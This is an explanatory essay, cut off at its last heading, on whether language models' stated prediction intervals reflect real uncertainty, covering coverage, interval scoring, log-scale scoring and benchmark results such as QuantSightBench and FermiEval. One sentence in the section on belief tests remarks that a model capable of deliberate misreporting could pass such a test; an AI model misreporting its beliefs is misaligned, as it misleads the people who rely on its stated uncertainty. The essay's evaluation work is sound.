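# Do the prediction intervals that language models state carry real information?

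## When is a stated interval a belief, and when is it decoration?

A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. People now use these models to estimate quantities such as next year's sales, the share of patients with some condition, or the population of a city, and the models often give a range as well as a single number. Weather services and central banks have long published their forecasts with ranges or full probabilities, because a single number doesn't show how far off it may be. But a range helps only if it reflects something about the question, and a language model might simply have learned to add a margin.

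In *QuantSightBench*, a benchmark of 1,000 numerical forecasting questions, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) show a typical answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which they asked to forecast the population of Montreal in 2027. The model gave a point forecast of about 4.76 million for the metropolitan area and, without being asked, a "plausible range" from about 4.52 million to about 4.96 million. It explained the low end as a decline of the kind that Quebec's statistics institute projects, and the high end as a continuation of the recent trend.

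The single number, 4.76 million, is the point estimate. If it is read as a median, the true figure is equally likely to fall above or below it. A median is the 50% quantile, and other quantiles work the same way. The prompt in *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) describes the 5% quantile as a value with "only a 5 percent chance the true value is below this". The 5% and 95% quantiles together make a prediction interval, which should contain the true value with 90% probability, called the nominal level. GPT-5.1 gave no nominal level, so nobody can check its range. The same two bounds would be a modest claim at 50% and a bold one at 99%. Benchmark prompts therefore usually fix the level and ask for three numbers, though they use different names for the interval. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) requests a 95% "credible interval", and *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) tests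 "confidence intervals".

Even if GPT-5.1 had attached 90% to its range, the real population in 2027 would not show whether the 90% was right, because a correct 90% interval misses one time in ten. Checking it takes many answers. Coverage is the share of answers in which the true value falls inside the interval, and intervals are calibrated when their coverage matches the stated level. Sharpness is how narrow the intervals are. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) gives the standard account of how the two relate. Calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes, while sharpness depends only on the forecasts, and a sharper forecast is better only as long as it stays calibrated.

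### Two hypotheses

The bounds for Montreal lie 5.0% below and 4.2% above the point estimate of 4.76 million. Adding and subtracting 5% would give nearly the same range. If GPT-5.1 uses a margin of about 5% for every question, its ranges are decoration and carry no information about how uncertain it is on each one.

Suppose a model gives a point estimate *m* and an interval from *l* to *u* for a true value *y*. A padding rule is a fixed recipe that computes *l* and *u* from *m* in the same way for every question, for instance *l* = 0.95*m* and *u* = 1.05*m*. The decoration hypothesis is that a model's intervals come from such a rule plus noise from rounding and variation between repeated answers. If the hypothesis is true, the bounds don't help predict *y* once *m* is known, which can be tested.

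If a stated interval expresses a belief, its bounds are informative and should meet four conditions. First, they should respond to evidence. If the model is told that the statistics institute has withdrawn its projection of a decline, its lower bound for Montreal's population should rise. Second, wider intervals should go with larger errors. Third, when an interval extends further below the estimate than above it, true values far from the estimate should mostly fall below it. Fourth, the model's answers should be consistent when the question changes form. If its 90% interval for Montreal has an upper bound of 4.96 million, then in a fresh conversation it should put the chance of a higher population at about 5%.

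Real intervals may well fall between belief and decoration. If a model puts ±5% around its estimates of city populations and ±50% around its estimates of start-up valuations, its intervals carry some coarse information, because the bounds depend on more than the point estimate.

A default answer is weaker evidence of decoration than it may seem, because an estimator with no information should give the same answer every time. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) asked models for a mean and a standard deviation for each coefficient in a regression, meaning how strongly each feature affects the outcome and how unsure the model is about that effect. When they replaced the feature names with "feature_1", "feature_2" and so on, Claude Opus 4.7 returned mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on every draw. (Similarly, in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based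 Calibrated Prior* (2025), GPT-4o without context gave a standard deviation of 0.1 in 46 of 50 cases.) It is more suspicious that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with the same lack of evidence as Claude, mostly gave much smaller standard deviations, between 0.3 and 0.5. The results with the real feature names matter more. The means clearly improved predictions on one of four benchmarks and marginally on two others, but the coverage of the stated uncertainty ranged from 10% to 100%. Evidence can therefore improve a model's point estimates without making its stated uncertainty reliable.

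Whether a language model can believe anything is a separate dispute. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, find it plausible that these models have degrees of confidence, but call the evidence inconclusive and warn that current techniques may fail to measure such states even if they exist. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, count an internal representation as belief-like to the degree that it is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used when the model produces its output. The four behaviours above are a weaker requirement. A system could show all of them while philosophers still disagreed about whether it has beliefs, but someone using its intervals would have little reason to care about that disagreement.

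Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested belief in this thinner sense in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked models for the probability that a patient has a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. If the stated probability is the model's belief, it should sum up everything the model can tell about the patient, so also knowing the diagnosis should not improve a prediction of the true condition. It did improve the prediction in all sixteen combinations of model and dataset. The improvement was modest for the stronger models, with prediction error falling by about 5 to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, against 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The same reasoning applies to intervals, though an interval can go wrong in more ways than a single probability. Passing such a test shows only that it failed to refute the claim that the model believes what it states,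 and a model capable of deliberate misreporting could pass too. Yamin and colleagues also keep this question apart from calibration, since a decision maker can sincerely hold a badly calibrated belief.

### Miscalibrated or uninformative

In this invented example, models A and B give 80% intervals for the same five questions. To keep the arithmetic easy, both models' point estimate is always 100.

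| Question | True value | Model A | Model A, widths doubled | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a football pitch (metres) | 103 | 98–102, miss | 96–104, hit | 70–130, hit |
| Seats in a regional parliament | 96 | 95–105, hit | 90–110, hit | 70–130, hit |
| Daily passengers at a rural station | 107 | 90–110, hit | 80–120, hit | 70–130, hit |
| Turnout at a public meeting | 76 | 85–115, miss | 70–130, hit | 70–130, hit |
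| First-week orders at a new shop | 145 | 80–120, miss | 60–140, miss | 70–130, miss |
| **Coverage** | | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Model B pads every estimate by 30% and achieves the intended 80% coverage. Model A's intervals are half as wide as they should be, and its coverage is only 40%. But A is more useful to someone who has time to double-check only two of the five answers, because its two widest intervals belong to its two worst estimates. Doubling the width of A's intervals also raises its coverage to 80%, with an average width of about 42, compared with B's 60. B's intervals are all equally wide, so they give no grounds for choosing which answers to check, and multiplying them by a common factor wouldn't change that.

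Five questions are too few to judge a real model, but the same arithmetic applies to a longer list. If nine in ten of a model's point estimates fall within 30% of the truth, then putting plus or minus 30% on every answer gives 90% coverage, purely because of how accurate the point estimates are. Conversely, halving the width of correct 90% intervals reduces coverage to about 59% if the errors follow a normal curve, but it doesn't change the ranking of the answers from most to least certain.

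Statisticians and engineers encountered this problem well before anyone tested language models. In *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, which studied neural networks that locate objects in images, Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) observe that a forecaster who attaches the average error to every case can look perfectly calibrated, even though the figure is uninformative about any particular case. *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction* (2021) makes the same observation about predictions in chemistry. For simple overconfidence, which was Model A's problem, Levi and colleagues found that multiplying all the stated uncertainties by a single factor worked as well as much more complex corrections.

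They also constructed an example in which the widths vary but carry no information. The outcome *y* follows a standard normal distribution. For each forecast, the forecaster draws an independent standard normal number *z* and states a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, with centre 0 and scale |*z*|. The ratio of two independent standard normal numbers follows a standard Cauchy distribution, and so does *y*/|*z*|. The outcome therefore falls below each stated quantile exactly as often as it should, and coverage is right at every nominal level, even though the widths are random. So neither good coverage nor varied widths show that the intervals are informative. The check that matters is whether errors are larger when the stated uncertainty is larger.

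An interval of constant width can be correct. In a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, each day has its own expected value μ, and the outcome scatters around μ with variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ and gives a 90% interval of μ ± 1.64. A "climatological" forecaster ignores the day's conditions and always gives 0 ± 2.33. Both have 90% coverage, but the second is plainly worse. The ideal forecaster's interval also never changes width, because every day is equally uncertain. Adding a fixed margin to a good point estimate would therefore be correct in this setting. Testing whether stated intervals are beliefs or decoration requires questions that differ in difficulty.

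A language model's stated uncertainty can be too wide or too narrow overall, or it can fail to track the model's errors, and real models can show one fault without the other. Renda and colleagues had language models state probability distributions for averages and proportions from three databases. On health survey data, the stated uncertainty was a good guide to accuracy, although several models made their distributions too wide or too narrow. On salaries from the job site Glassdoor, the spreads looked reasonably calibrated compared with a statistical estimate from five data points, but errors were not reliably larger where the models stated more uncertainty.

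Studies still use coverage to measure both properties. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026), which had eight models predict how well algorithms would perform, presents coverage as a direct answer to whether a stated range is "informative for a practitioner". Coverage can't answer that because, as Qin and Andriushchenko point out, a range from minus infinity to plus infinity has perfect coverage.

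### Symmetry

An interval's shape is poor evidence of whether it is a belief or decoration, even though a symmetric range looks mechanical and a lopsided one looks as if the model had weighed something.

An interval can be symmetric and still express an honest belief, and a mechanical rule can produce an asymmetric one. One worked example in the OPENESTIMATE prompt gives quantiles of 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30 degrees for a city's average summer temperature, which is reasonable if the average could as easily be two degrees higher as two degrees lower. The interval from 80 to 125 around 100 reaches 20 down and 25 up, which looks like a view about upside risk, but it comes from dividing and multiplying by 1.25, so it is symmetric in ratios. The OPENESTIMATE example for home prices, in thousands of dollars, has a median of 420 and outer quantiles of 280 and 680. The upper side is nearly twice as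 long as the lower in dollars, but the ratios are 1.62 and 1.5, so most of the asymmetry comes from the choice of scale.

Lopsided intervals would be evidence of belief if the lopsidedness changed from question to question in a way no fixed rule on either scale reproduces, and if it matched the side on which the large errors fall. The Montreal range extends 240,000 people below the estimate and 200,000 above it, and the model named a possible decline as the reason. One answer isn't enough to tell whether this difference reflects a belief about migration or comes from rounding a 5% margin, with an explanation written to fit.

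### Acting on the range

An engineer who sizes water mains for Montreal will build for the upper bound, because a shortage costs more than spare capacity. If the upper bound of 4.96 million reflects evidence about growth, it is a reason to spend money on capacity for the extra 200,000 people. If the model only added 4% to its point estimate, the engineer could have chosen that margin without the model, and might have chosen a larger one based on the cost of a shortage.

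In other uses the width enters the calculation directly. Zou and Liu study regressions that combine a model's guess about each coefficient with a small sample of data, weighting the guess by its stated standard deviation. With 20 observations, noise of variance 1 and uncorrelated standardized features, a stated standard deviation of 1 gives the guess about 5% of the weight in the final estimate, while 0.1 gives it 83%. If the model states 0.1 by default, regardless of what it knows about the coefficient, its guess will outweigh the data without justification.

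## How are intervals scored, and what do the scores miss?

Coverage is the simplest way to grade intervals, and it is easy to game. Infinitely wide ranges overshoot a 90% target, but a forecaster can also hit it exactly with useless ranges, by answering "between zero and a trillion" on nine questions out of ten and giving a range that is certainly wrong on the tenth.

Scores can also penalize width, with a fixed penalty per unit of width and a fixed reward for each hit. Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993), in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation*, found that losses of this kind can lead to paradoxical intervals. Suppose the forecaster's errors follow a normal curve that is narrow on some questions and wide on others. Where the curve is narrow, a short interval is almost certain to hit. Where it is wide, each extra unit of width raises the chance of a hit only slightly. If the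 curve is wide enough, the penalty for adding any width outweighs the expected reward, so the forecaster scores best on average by giving a single point that will almost certainly miss. The forecaster then gives the most precise answers on the questions where they know least.

In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) simulated a series whose next value is sometimes easy and sometimes hard to predict, and compared three methods for constructing 95% prediction intervals over 100,000 steps. The last column gives the interval score (lower is better).

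| Rule | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width follows the current uncertainty | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Same interval at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Smallest average width that gives 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The first rule, which uses the true 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles at each step, has the best interval score. The third rule looks best on coverage and average width alone, but its interval shrinks to a single point whenever the standard deviation of the next value exceeds 7.36.

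### The interval score

Write α for the share of misses that the nominal level allows, so α is 0.1 for a 90% interval. For bounds *l* and *u* and a true value *y*, the interval score is

(*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance by which *y* lies outside the interval).

The distance is zero when the interval contains *y*. For a 90% interval from 80 to 120, 2/α is 20. If the truth is 100, the score is the width, 40. If the truth is 130, the interval misses by 10, and the score is 40 + 20 × 10 = 240. A truth of 121 gives 60, so a near miss raises the score much less than a bad one. A truth of 81 gives 40, the same as 100, because the score doesn't depend on where inside the interval the truth falls.

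Many papers call the interval score the Winkler score. Gneiting and Raftery (2007) trace it to Dunsmore in 1968 and to Winkler's *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Interval Estimation* in 1972, and place it within a general theory of scoring. In 1995 Hamill and Wilks used an equivalent score for 50% intervals and remarked that a strategy for gaming it "was not obvious". No such strategy exists, at least for a forecaster who wants the best expected score, because the interval score is proper, meaning that honest reporting minimises the expected score.

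The proof is short. If *Y* is the unknown outcome, the expected score is

(*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × E max(0, *l* − *Y*) + (2/α) × E max(0, *Y* − *u*),

where E stands for the average under the forecaster's own beliefs. Now raise *u* by a tiny amount. The width grows by that amount for certain. The penalty for outcomes above *u* shrinks by 2/α times that amount, but only if *Y* does lie above *u*. The derivative with respect to *u* is therefore

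1 − (2/α) × P(*Y* > *u*),

and setting it to zero gives P(*Y* > *u*) = α/2. The derivative increases with *u*, so this is a minimum. The same argument for the lower bound gives P(*Y* < *l*) = α/2. For a 90% interval, the best report leaves 5% on each side. A forecaster who puts the chance of a value above 120 at 10% should not stop at 120, because moving the bound to 121 costs 1 point and saves about 20 × 0.10 = 2 in expectation.

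The result holds for the equal-tailed interval. Many other intervals contain 90% of the probability, and a forecaster might prefer the shortest. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, proved that for practically relevant classes of distributions no score makes the shortest interval the best report. For equal-tailed intervals they found a large family of proper scores, but essentially only Winkler's is both symmetric and unaffected when the bounds and the outcome shift by the same amount.

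Studies of language models don't always meet this condition. Qin and Andriushchenko prompt models for a lower bound, a median and an upper bound at a given level, without specifying how to divide the remaining probability between the two sides. One method in *LLMs are Overconfident* collects the most probable answers until their combined probability exceeds the target, then takes the range they span. This range is closer to a shortest interval than to an equal-tailed one, but the study still uses the interval score to grade it.

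### From two bounds to a whole distribution

Each bound of an interval is a quantile and can be scored separately. The pinball loss of a stated quantile *q* at level τ is τ × (*y* − *q*) if the outcome *y* is above *q*, and (1 − τ) × (*q* − *y*) if it is below. For a 95% quantile, the loss is 9.5 if the stated value is 10 too low but only 0.5 if it is 10 too high, so it is better to set the value high.

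The interval score is the sum of the two pinball losses multiplied by 2/α. With bounds of 80 and 120 and a truth of 130, the lower bound contributes 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 and the upper bound 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. They add up to 12, and 20 × 12 is again 240. Because the score can be split by bound, researchers can check whether a model's poor score comes mainly from its lower or upper bounds.

If a forecaster gives a median and several intervals, the weighted interval score combines them. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, define it for *K* intervals as

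(½ × |*y* − median| + the sum of (α/2) × interval score over all levels) / (*K* + ½).

Suppose the forecaster adds a median of 100 and a 50% interval from 92 to 108. If the true value is 130, the median contributes 15, the 50% interval 0.25 × 104 = 26 and the 90% interval 0.05 × 240 = 12. These add up to 53, and dividing by 2.5 gives a weighted score of 21.2. A point forecast of 100 would have an error of 30, so stating some uncertainty reduced the loss. If the true value is 100, the weighted score is 2.4, while the point forecast has an error of zero. Bracher and colleagues designed their version of the weighted score for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected a median and eleven intervals from each team. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) still uses the same eleven levels for epidemic forecasts.

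With more and more evenly spaced levels, the weighted interval score approaches the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits to Matheson and Winkler in 1976. If *F*(*x*) is the stated probability that the outcome is at most *x*, the CRPS is the integral over all *x* of the squared difference between *F*(*x*) and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the true value. Gneiting and Raftery give an equivalent form that is easier to compute from samples:

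CRPS = E|*X* − *y*| − ½ E|*X* − *X*′|,

where *X* and *X*′ are independent draws from the stated distribution. If a model's answers to one question are 90, 100 and 110 and the truth is 130, the average distance to the truth is 30 and the average distance between two draws is 8.9. The CRPS is 30 − 4.4 = 25.6. If all three answers were 100, the second term would vanish and the CRPS would be the plain error of 30.

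These scores all depend on distance, whereas the logarithmic score, another common proper score, depends only on the probability given to the value that occurred. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. The first has mean 60 and a wide spread, and the second has mean 80 and a narrower spread. The first gets a slightly better logarithmic score because its longer tail gives 190 a higher probability. The second gets a better weighted interval score, 87.8 against 103.9, because its quantiles are closer to 190. The second forecast was more useful for planning hospital beds, though the logarithmic score may be the better choice where a single badly misjudged forecast would do serious harm.

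### Scoring on logarithms

An interval score is in the units of the question, which causes problems when a benchmark mixes units. A range of ±5% around 4.76 million inhabitants has a width of 476,000, while the same percentage range around a 100-metre pitch has a width of 10. If the two scores are averaged, the model's answer about the pitch makes no visible difference.

Qin and Andriushchenko therefore take the logarithm of both bounds and of the true value before computing the score. Both ranges are then about 0.10 wide, and a true value 10% above the upper bound adds a penalty of about 1.9 points, whether the question is about people or metres. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) shows that an absolute error on the log scale is close to a percentage error when the forecast and outcome are not too far apart.

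The score remains proper because quantiles survive the change of scale. The logarithm is an increasing function, so *Y* is below 80 exactly when log *Y* is below log 80. If 80 is the 5% quantile of *Y*, then log 80 is the 5% quantile of log *Y*, and an honest forecaster has no reason to change either bound. (This would fail for means, since the average of the logarithms is not the logarithm of the average.)

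Other ways of putting questions on a common scale can make a proper score improper. Bosse and colleagues warn against taking the logarithm of the finished score, which favoured overconfident models in their simulation, and against dividing the score by the outcome. Dividing by the outcome gives small outcomes extra weight, so a forecaster gains by shifting the interval down. The lognormal distribution in the next example has a true 90% interval of 44 to 228, but a forecaster would get the best expected score under this rule by reporting about 34 to 177.

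Bracher and colleagues argue for scoring forecasts on their original scale, because predicting 200 deaths when 400 people die should count for more than predicting 2 when 4 die. That makes sense for an epidemic, where the unit is the same throughout, but a benchmark that mixes populations with pitch lengths has no common unit for comparing the size of errors. Even with a common unit, the choice of scale matters. When Bosse and colleagues rescored European COVID-19 forecasts on a logarithmic scale, the ranking of models on individual forecasts mostly stayed the same, but their ranking by average score changed considerably. The logarithmic scores penalized missing the start of a wave more and overshooting a peak less.

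Logarithms don't work for zero or negative numbers. A 90% interval of 0 to 40 deaths has infinite width on the log scale, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the bounds and the outcome before taking logarithms, but the choice of constant then affects the score. This interval has a width of 6.0 with 0.1 added, 3.7 with 1 and 1.6 with 10. According to Bosse and colleagues, the constant hardly matters for values more than 50 times its size. On a mixed benchmark, no single constant is small for every question. An inflation rate of 3%, for example, is tiny next to 1 if it is written as 0.03 but not if it is written as 3. Adding a fixed constant doesn't help with a company's profit, which can be negative by any amount. Qin and Andriushchenko's formula has no rule for such cases.

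On the log scale, a single mistake can also outweigh many ordinary answers. If a model gives a population in millions, as "4.5 to 5.0", when it should give the number of inhabitants, it misses by a factor of almost a million. The penalty is about 275 points, as much as the combined width of more than 2,700 ordinary ±5% ranges. In a benchmark of 1,000 questions, this one answer raises the average score by almost 0.3.

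Published scores are also hard to compare because they use different logarithms and nominal levels. *LLMs are Overconfident* measures intervals in powers of ten, while Qin and Andriushchenko appear to use natural logarithms, which makes the same interval's score 2.3 times larger. The nominal level matters even more, because the penalty factor 2/α is 20 at 90% and 200 at 99%. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, the average score of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, rises from 27.9 for 90% intervals to 237.6 for 99% intervals. Most of that increase comes from the heavier penalty, so the 99% intervals aren't necessarily eight times worse.

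### A skewed example

A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal curve. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that a start-up's revenue is lognormal with a median of 100 and a log standard deviation of 0.5. Revenue is then as likely to be above 200 as below 50. The table compares three intervals that each contain about 90% of the probability.

| Interval | Width | Chance below | Chance above | Expected score | Expected score on natural logs |
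|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-tailed, 44 to 228 | 184 | 5% | 5% | 250 | 2.1 |
| Symmetric around the median, 8 to 192 | 184 | almost 0 | 9.6% | 292 | 3.6 |
| Shortest, 31 to 195 | 164 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 267 | 2.3 |

The first two intervals have the same coverage and width, but the symmetric one misses only on the upper side, and by larger amounts, so its expected score is 17% worse. When the score is computed on logarithms, it is about 75% worse, because a lower bound of 8 allows for a twelvefold fall that the forecaster considers practically impossible. The shortest interval is 20 points narrower but still scores worse, because this score doesn't reward shifting the probability of a miss to one side.

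The 42-point difference is hard to detect because it comes from a minority of misses with large penalties. It would take about 70 independent questions of exactly this kind for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error. Real benchmarks mix skewed and symmetric quantities, which makes a fault in the shape even harder to detect from the average score.

### Equal scores for different reasons

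You can't tell from an average score why it is good. In this invented example, half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the errors of the point estimates are normally distributed around zero. All intervals are 90% intervals centred on the point estimate.

| Forecaster | Standard deviation of errors (easy, hard) | Margin on each side (easy, hard) | Coverage | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
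| Width fits each question | 5, 15 | 8.2, 24.7 | 90% | 41.3 |
| Constant width, better point estimates | 3.9, 11.8 | 15.1, 15.1 | 90% | 41.3 |
| Constant width | 5, 15 | 19.2, 19.2 | 90% | 52.6 |
| Width follows difficulty but is 38% too small | 5, 15 | 5.1, 15.2 | 69% | 52.6 |

The first two forecasters have the same score and the same coverage. One can tell easy questions from hard ones, while the other has errors that are 22% smaller and adds the same well-chosen margin every time. The last two also tie. As with model A earlier, multiplying every width by the same factor would correct the overconfident forecaster's intervals. A factor of 1.6 lowers the score to 41.3. The constant width is already the best one, so no multiplier can improve it.

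Bracher and colleagues compare two models that forecast influenza in the United States in the 2016/17 season. Their intervals were about equally wide on average. The first model's 80% intervals contained 100% of the outcomes and the second's contained 88%, so the second was closer to the nominal level. Yet the first had the better weighted interval score, 0.25 percentage points against 0.35, because its penalties for misses were smaller. Splitting the score into width, overprediction and underprediction shows this, but it doesn't show whether the intervals were wider in the harder weeks.

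The best achievable score doesn't guarantee the right coverage either. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, explain that a model which can't represent the true distribution may reach its lowest (best) score by giving up some calibration for more informative forecasts. For example, Gneiting and Raftery took 16,015 forecasts of air pressure, each based on five runs of a weather model, and multiplied the spread of the runs by a common factor to obtain 90% intervals. Coverage reached 90% at a factor of 2.11, but the interval score was best at 1.72. With symmetric intervals and one common factor, the score is lowest when the intervals that miss make up 10% of the total width of all intervals, which may be more or less than 10% of their number. If narrow intervals miss more often than wide ones, coverage at the best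 score is below 90%.

Statisticians can separate some of these effects by splitting the average score into miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) describes this split for single quantiles, among other forecasts. It compares the scores of the original forecast, the same forecast after recalibration, and a constant reference forecast. Miscalibration is how much recalibration improves the score, discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecast scores than the constant one, and uncertainty is the constant forecast's score.

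*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) applied such a split to forecasts of the 1% quantile of daily returns on American stock futures between 2008 and 2022. A model using intraday trading data had the best (lowest) average score, 4.02, with miscalibration of 0.27 and discrimination of 1.83. A rule that took the 1% quantile of the previous 250 trading days scored 5.11, with miscalibration of only 0.08 but discrimination of 0.54. A standard test rejected the calibration of the intraday model but not of the 250-day rule. A bank supervisor who tested only calibration would therefore reject the more informative forecast and accept one that reacts slowly to a crisis.

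This split doesn't transfer directly to language models, because a constant bound is too weak a reference. Daily returns are all centred near zero, so a constant bound is a reasonable reference for them, and beating it requires some ability to tell when risk is high. On a benchmark that includes both city populations and football pitches, any constant upper bound would be far too high or far too low for almost every question. A model that added 10% to sensible point estimates would show excellent discrimination, even though its bounds carried no information about its uncertainty.

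The reference has to include the model's own point estimates. A padded baseline does this by putting the best intervals a fixed padding rule can produce around those estimates. If the model's stated intervals score better than the padded baseline on the same questions, more accurate point estimates can't be the reason, since both use the same ones. For a fair comparison, the padding should be fitted on different questions from those used for the test. A plain difference between the two average scores is safer than a ratio, because scores expressed relative to a reference are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, as Gneiting and Raftery show. Bosse and colleagues regard such ratios as established practice and largely unproblematic, so this is a minor concern compared with the choice of reference.

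## How often do stated intervals contain the true value?

In three studies published between October 2025 and April 2026, the intervals that language models stated contained the true value much less often than their nominal levels imply. The best model's coverage was about 11 percentage points below the nominal level, and the worst model's was more than 85 points below. The kind of question affects coverage about as much as the choice of model.

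### Three benchmarks

The mildest results come from QuantSightBench, which Qin and Andriushchenko published in April 2026. An automated pipeline generated its 1,000 questions from news articles about outcomes that became known between September 2025 and January 2026. For example, the models had to estimate the silver market's supply deficit in 2025 (the answer is 117.6 million ounces). The training data for all eleven models ended before September 2025. The models answered in three settings: with the question alone, with some background information, and with a tool for searching about 320,000 news articles.

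With the search tool, the 90% intervals of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro contained 79.1% of the 1,000 true values. The figure was 76.4% for Grok 4, 75.3% for GPT-5.4 and 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2, the lowest. Sampling error is about 3 points either way, so chance can't explain the shortfall from 90%, though it could affect the order of the top three.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, also from April 2026, tested models on existing statistics instead of future events. It used 400 questions, 100 each on personality traits by country, an American health survey, international health data and the job market. Eleven models gave an estimate and a 95% interval for each question. The intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6%, GPT-5.2 20.0% and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 9.5%.

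The oldest of the three, *LLMs are Overconfident* (October 2025), introduced a benchmark called FermiEval. It uses Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of something nobody looks up, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is a power of ten (10 to the 13th for the pennies), and the model gives the lower and upper exponents of its interval as whole numbers. On 500 test questions, the models' 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time on average. The paper tested small, inexpensive models, namely GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of Grok. It lists Grok-3-mini among its models but reports results for Grok-4-fast-non-reasoning, so it is unclear which Grok was tested.

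These figures are hard to compare because the nominal levels differ. The last column therefore shows roughly how many times wider the intervals would have to be to reach their nominal level, assuming that errors follow a normal curve centred on the estimate.

| Study | Model | Nominal level | Coverage | Widening needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Andriushchenko, April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 79.1% | 1.3 times |
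| Qin and Andriushchenko, April 2026 | DeepSeek v3.2 | 90% | 61.5% | 1.9 times |
| *LLMs are Overconfident*, October 2025 | Average of three small models | 99% | about 65% | 2.8 times |
| *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 42.6% | 3.5 times |
| *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, April 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95% | 9.5% | about 16 times |

### Why the figures differ

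Differences between models can't be the whole explanation, because both 2026 studies tested Claude Opus 4.5. On the news questions with background information, its 90% intervals contained the true value 65% to 73% of the time, depending on how long it reasoned. To reach 90%, those intervals would have needed to be 1.5 to 1.75 times as wide, compared with 3.5 times for its intervals on population statistics.

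News questions are often easier than they look, because a forecast usually starts from a recent value and many quantities change little in a few months. Some questions hardly require a forecast. Qin and Andriushchenko tried to remove questions that a model could answer by recall, but one of their published examples is how much climate finance developed countries have agreed to provide each year by 2035, which governments set at 300 billion dollars in November 2024. Another is the confirmed death toll, by October 2025, of an Air India crash in June of that year. A model that finds the right article can give a very narrow range and be correct. If the benchmark contains many such questions, coverage on the questions that do require a forecast is lower than the headline figures.

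The population questions have no such starting point. The researchers computed the answers from raw data and chose figures that don't appear word for word in published sources. A model has to estimate them from related facts, and it can make errors in the same direction many times. For percentage questions from the American health survey, the median prediction was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. Some questions also look ambiguous. One asks what percentage of Germans are "extremely high in Conscientiousness", which depends on the cutoff the researchers used. A careful forecaster would widen the interval to allow for that, or ask what the question means, as some of the models did.

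The "true" values in this study are estimates from samples, which lowers coverage somewhat. For a group of 500 respondents, a share of 20% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, or 9% of the share, so a model could be right about the whole population and still miss the sample figure. But this effect is far too small to explain the low coverage. To bring a correct 95% interval down to 44% coverage, the standard error would have to be more than three times the standard deviation implied by the model's interval. The models' median errors were also much larger than 9%, ranging from 16% to 93% of the true value, excluding one configuration that answered very few questions.

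Answer keys cause a different problem in the other two benchmarks. If the QuantSightBench pipeline extracted the wrong answer for 3% of the questions, a perfect forecaster's 90% intervals would cover only about 87%. On Fermi questions, the key often depends on a chain of assumptions. One question states that all humans together weigh about a trillion pounds and asks for the weight of all ants. The key gives 10 to the 11th pounds, but an older, often repeated estimate puts the total weight of ants at about that of humans, or 10 to the 12th.

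Refusals, by contrast, make coverage look better, at least if models skip the questions they find hard. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* calculates coverage from valid answers only. Claude Haiku gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the questions, and GPT-5-mini to a third at low reasoning effort. DeepSeek-Reasoner gave valid answers to only about 45 of the 400 questions at low effort, because it used up its limit of 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) before answering the others. Its median error on those 45 or so was 5.9%, compared with about 25% when it had room to answer nearly everything. Coverage in this study would probably have been even lower if the models had answered every question, so refusals don't explain why it is so far below coverage in the news benchmark.

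FermiEval's whole-number exponents can cause misses, but they should also make well-calibrated intervals slightly too wide. A quantity of about 3.2 million is halfway between 10 to the 6th and 10 to the 7th on a logarithmic scale, so an estimate that is only a few percent off can round to the wrong exponent. The prompt also tells models to give a single exponent when they are sure enough of it, and then any rounding error counts as a miss. But if a model assigns 97% probability to three neighbouring exponents and 2.5% to a fourth, its 99% interval must include the fourth, which raises the total to 99.5%. If the key is reliable, well-calibrated 99% intervals should therefore contain the keyed exponent at least 99% of the time, so 65% is a poor result even on this coarse scale.

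### Large numbers

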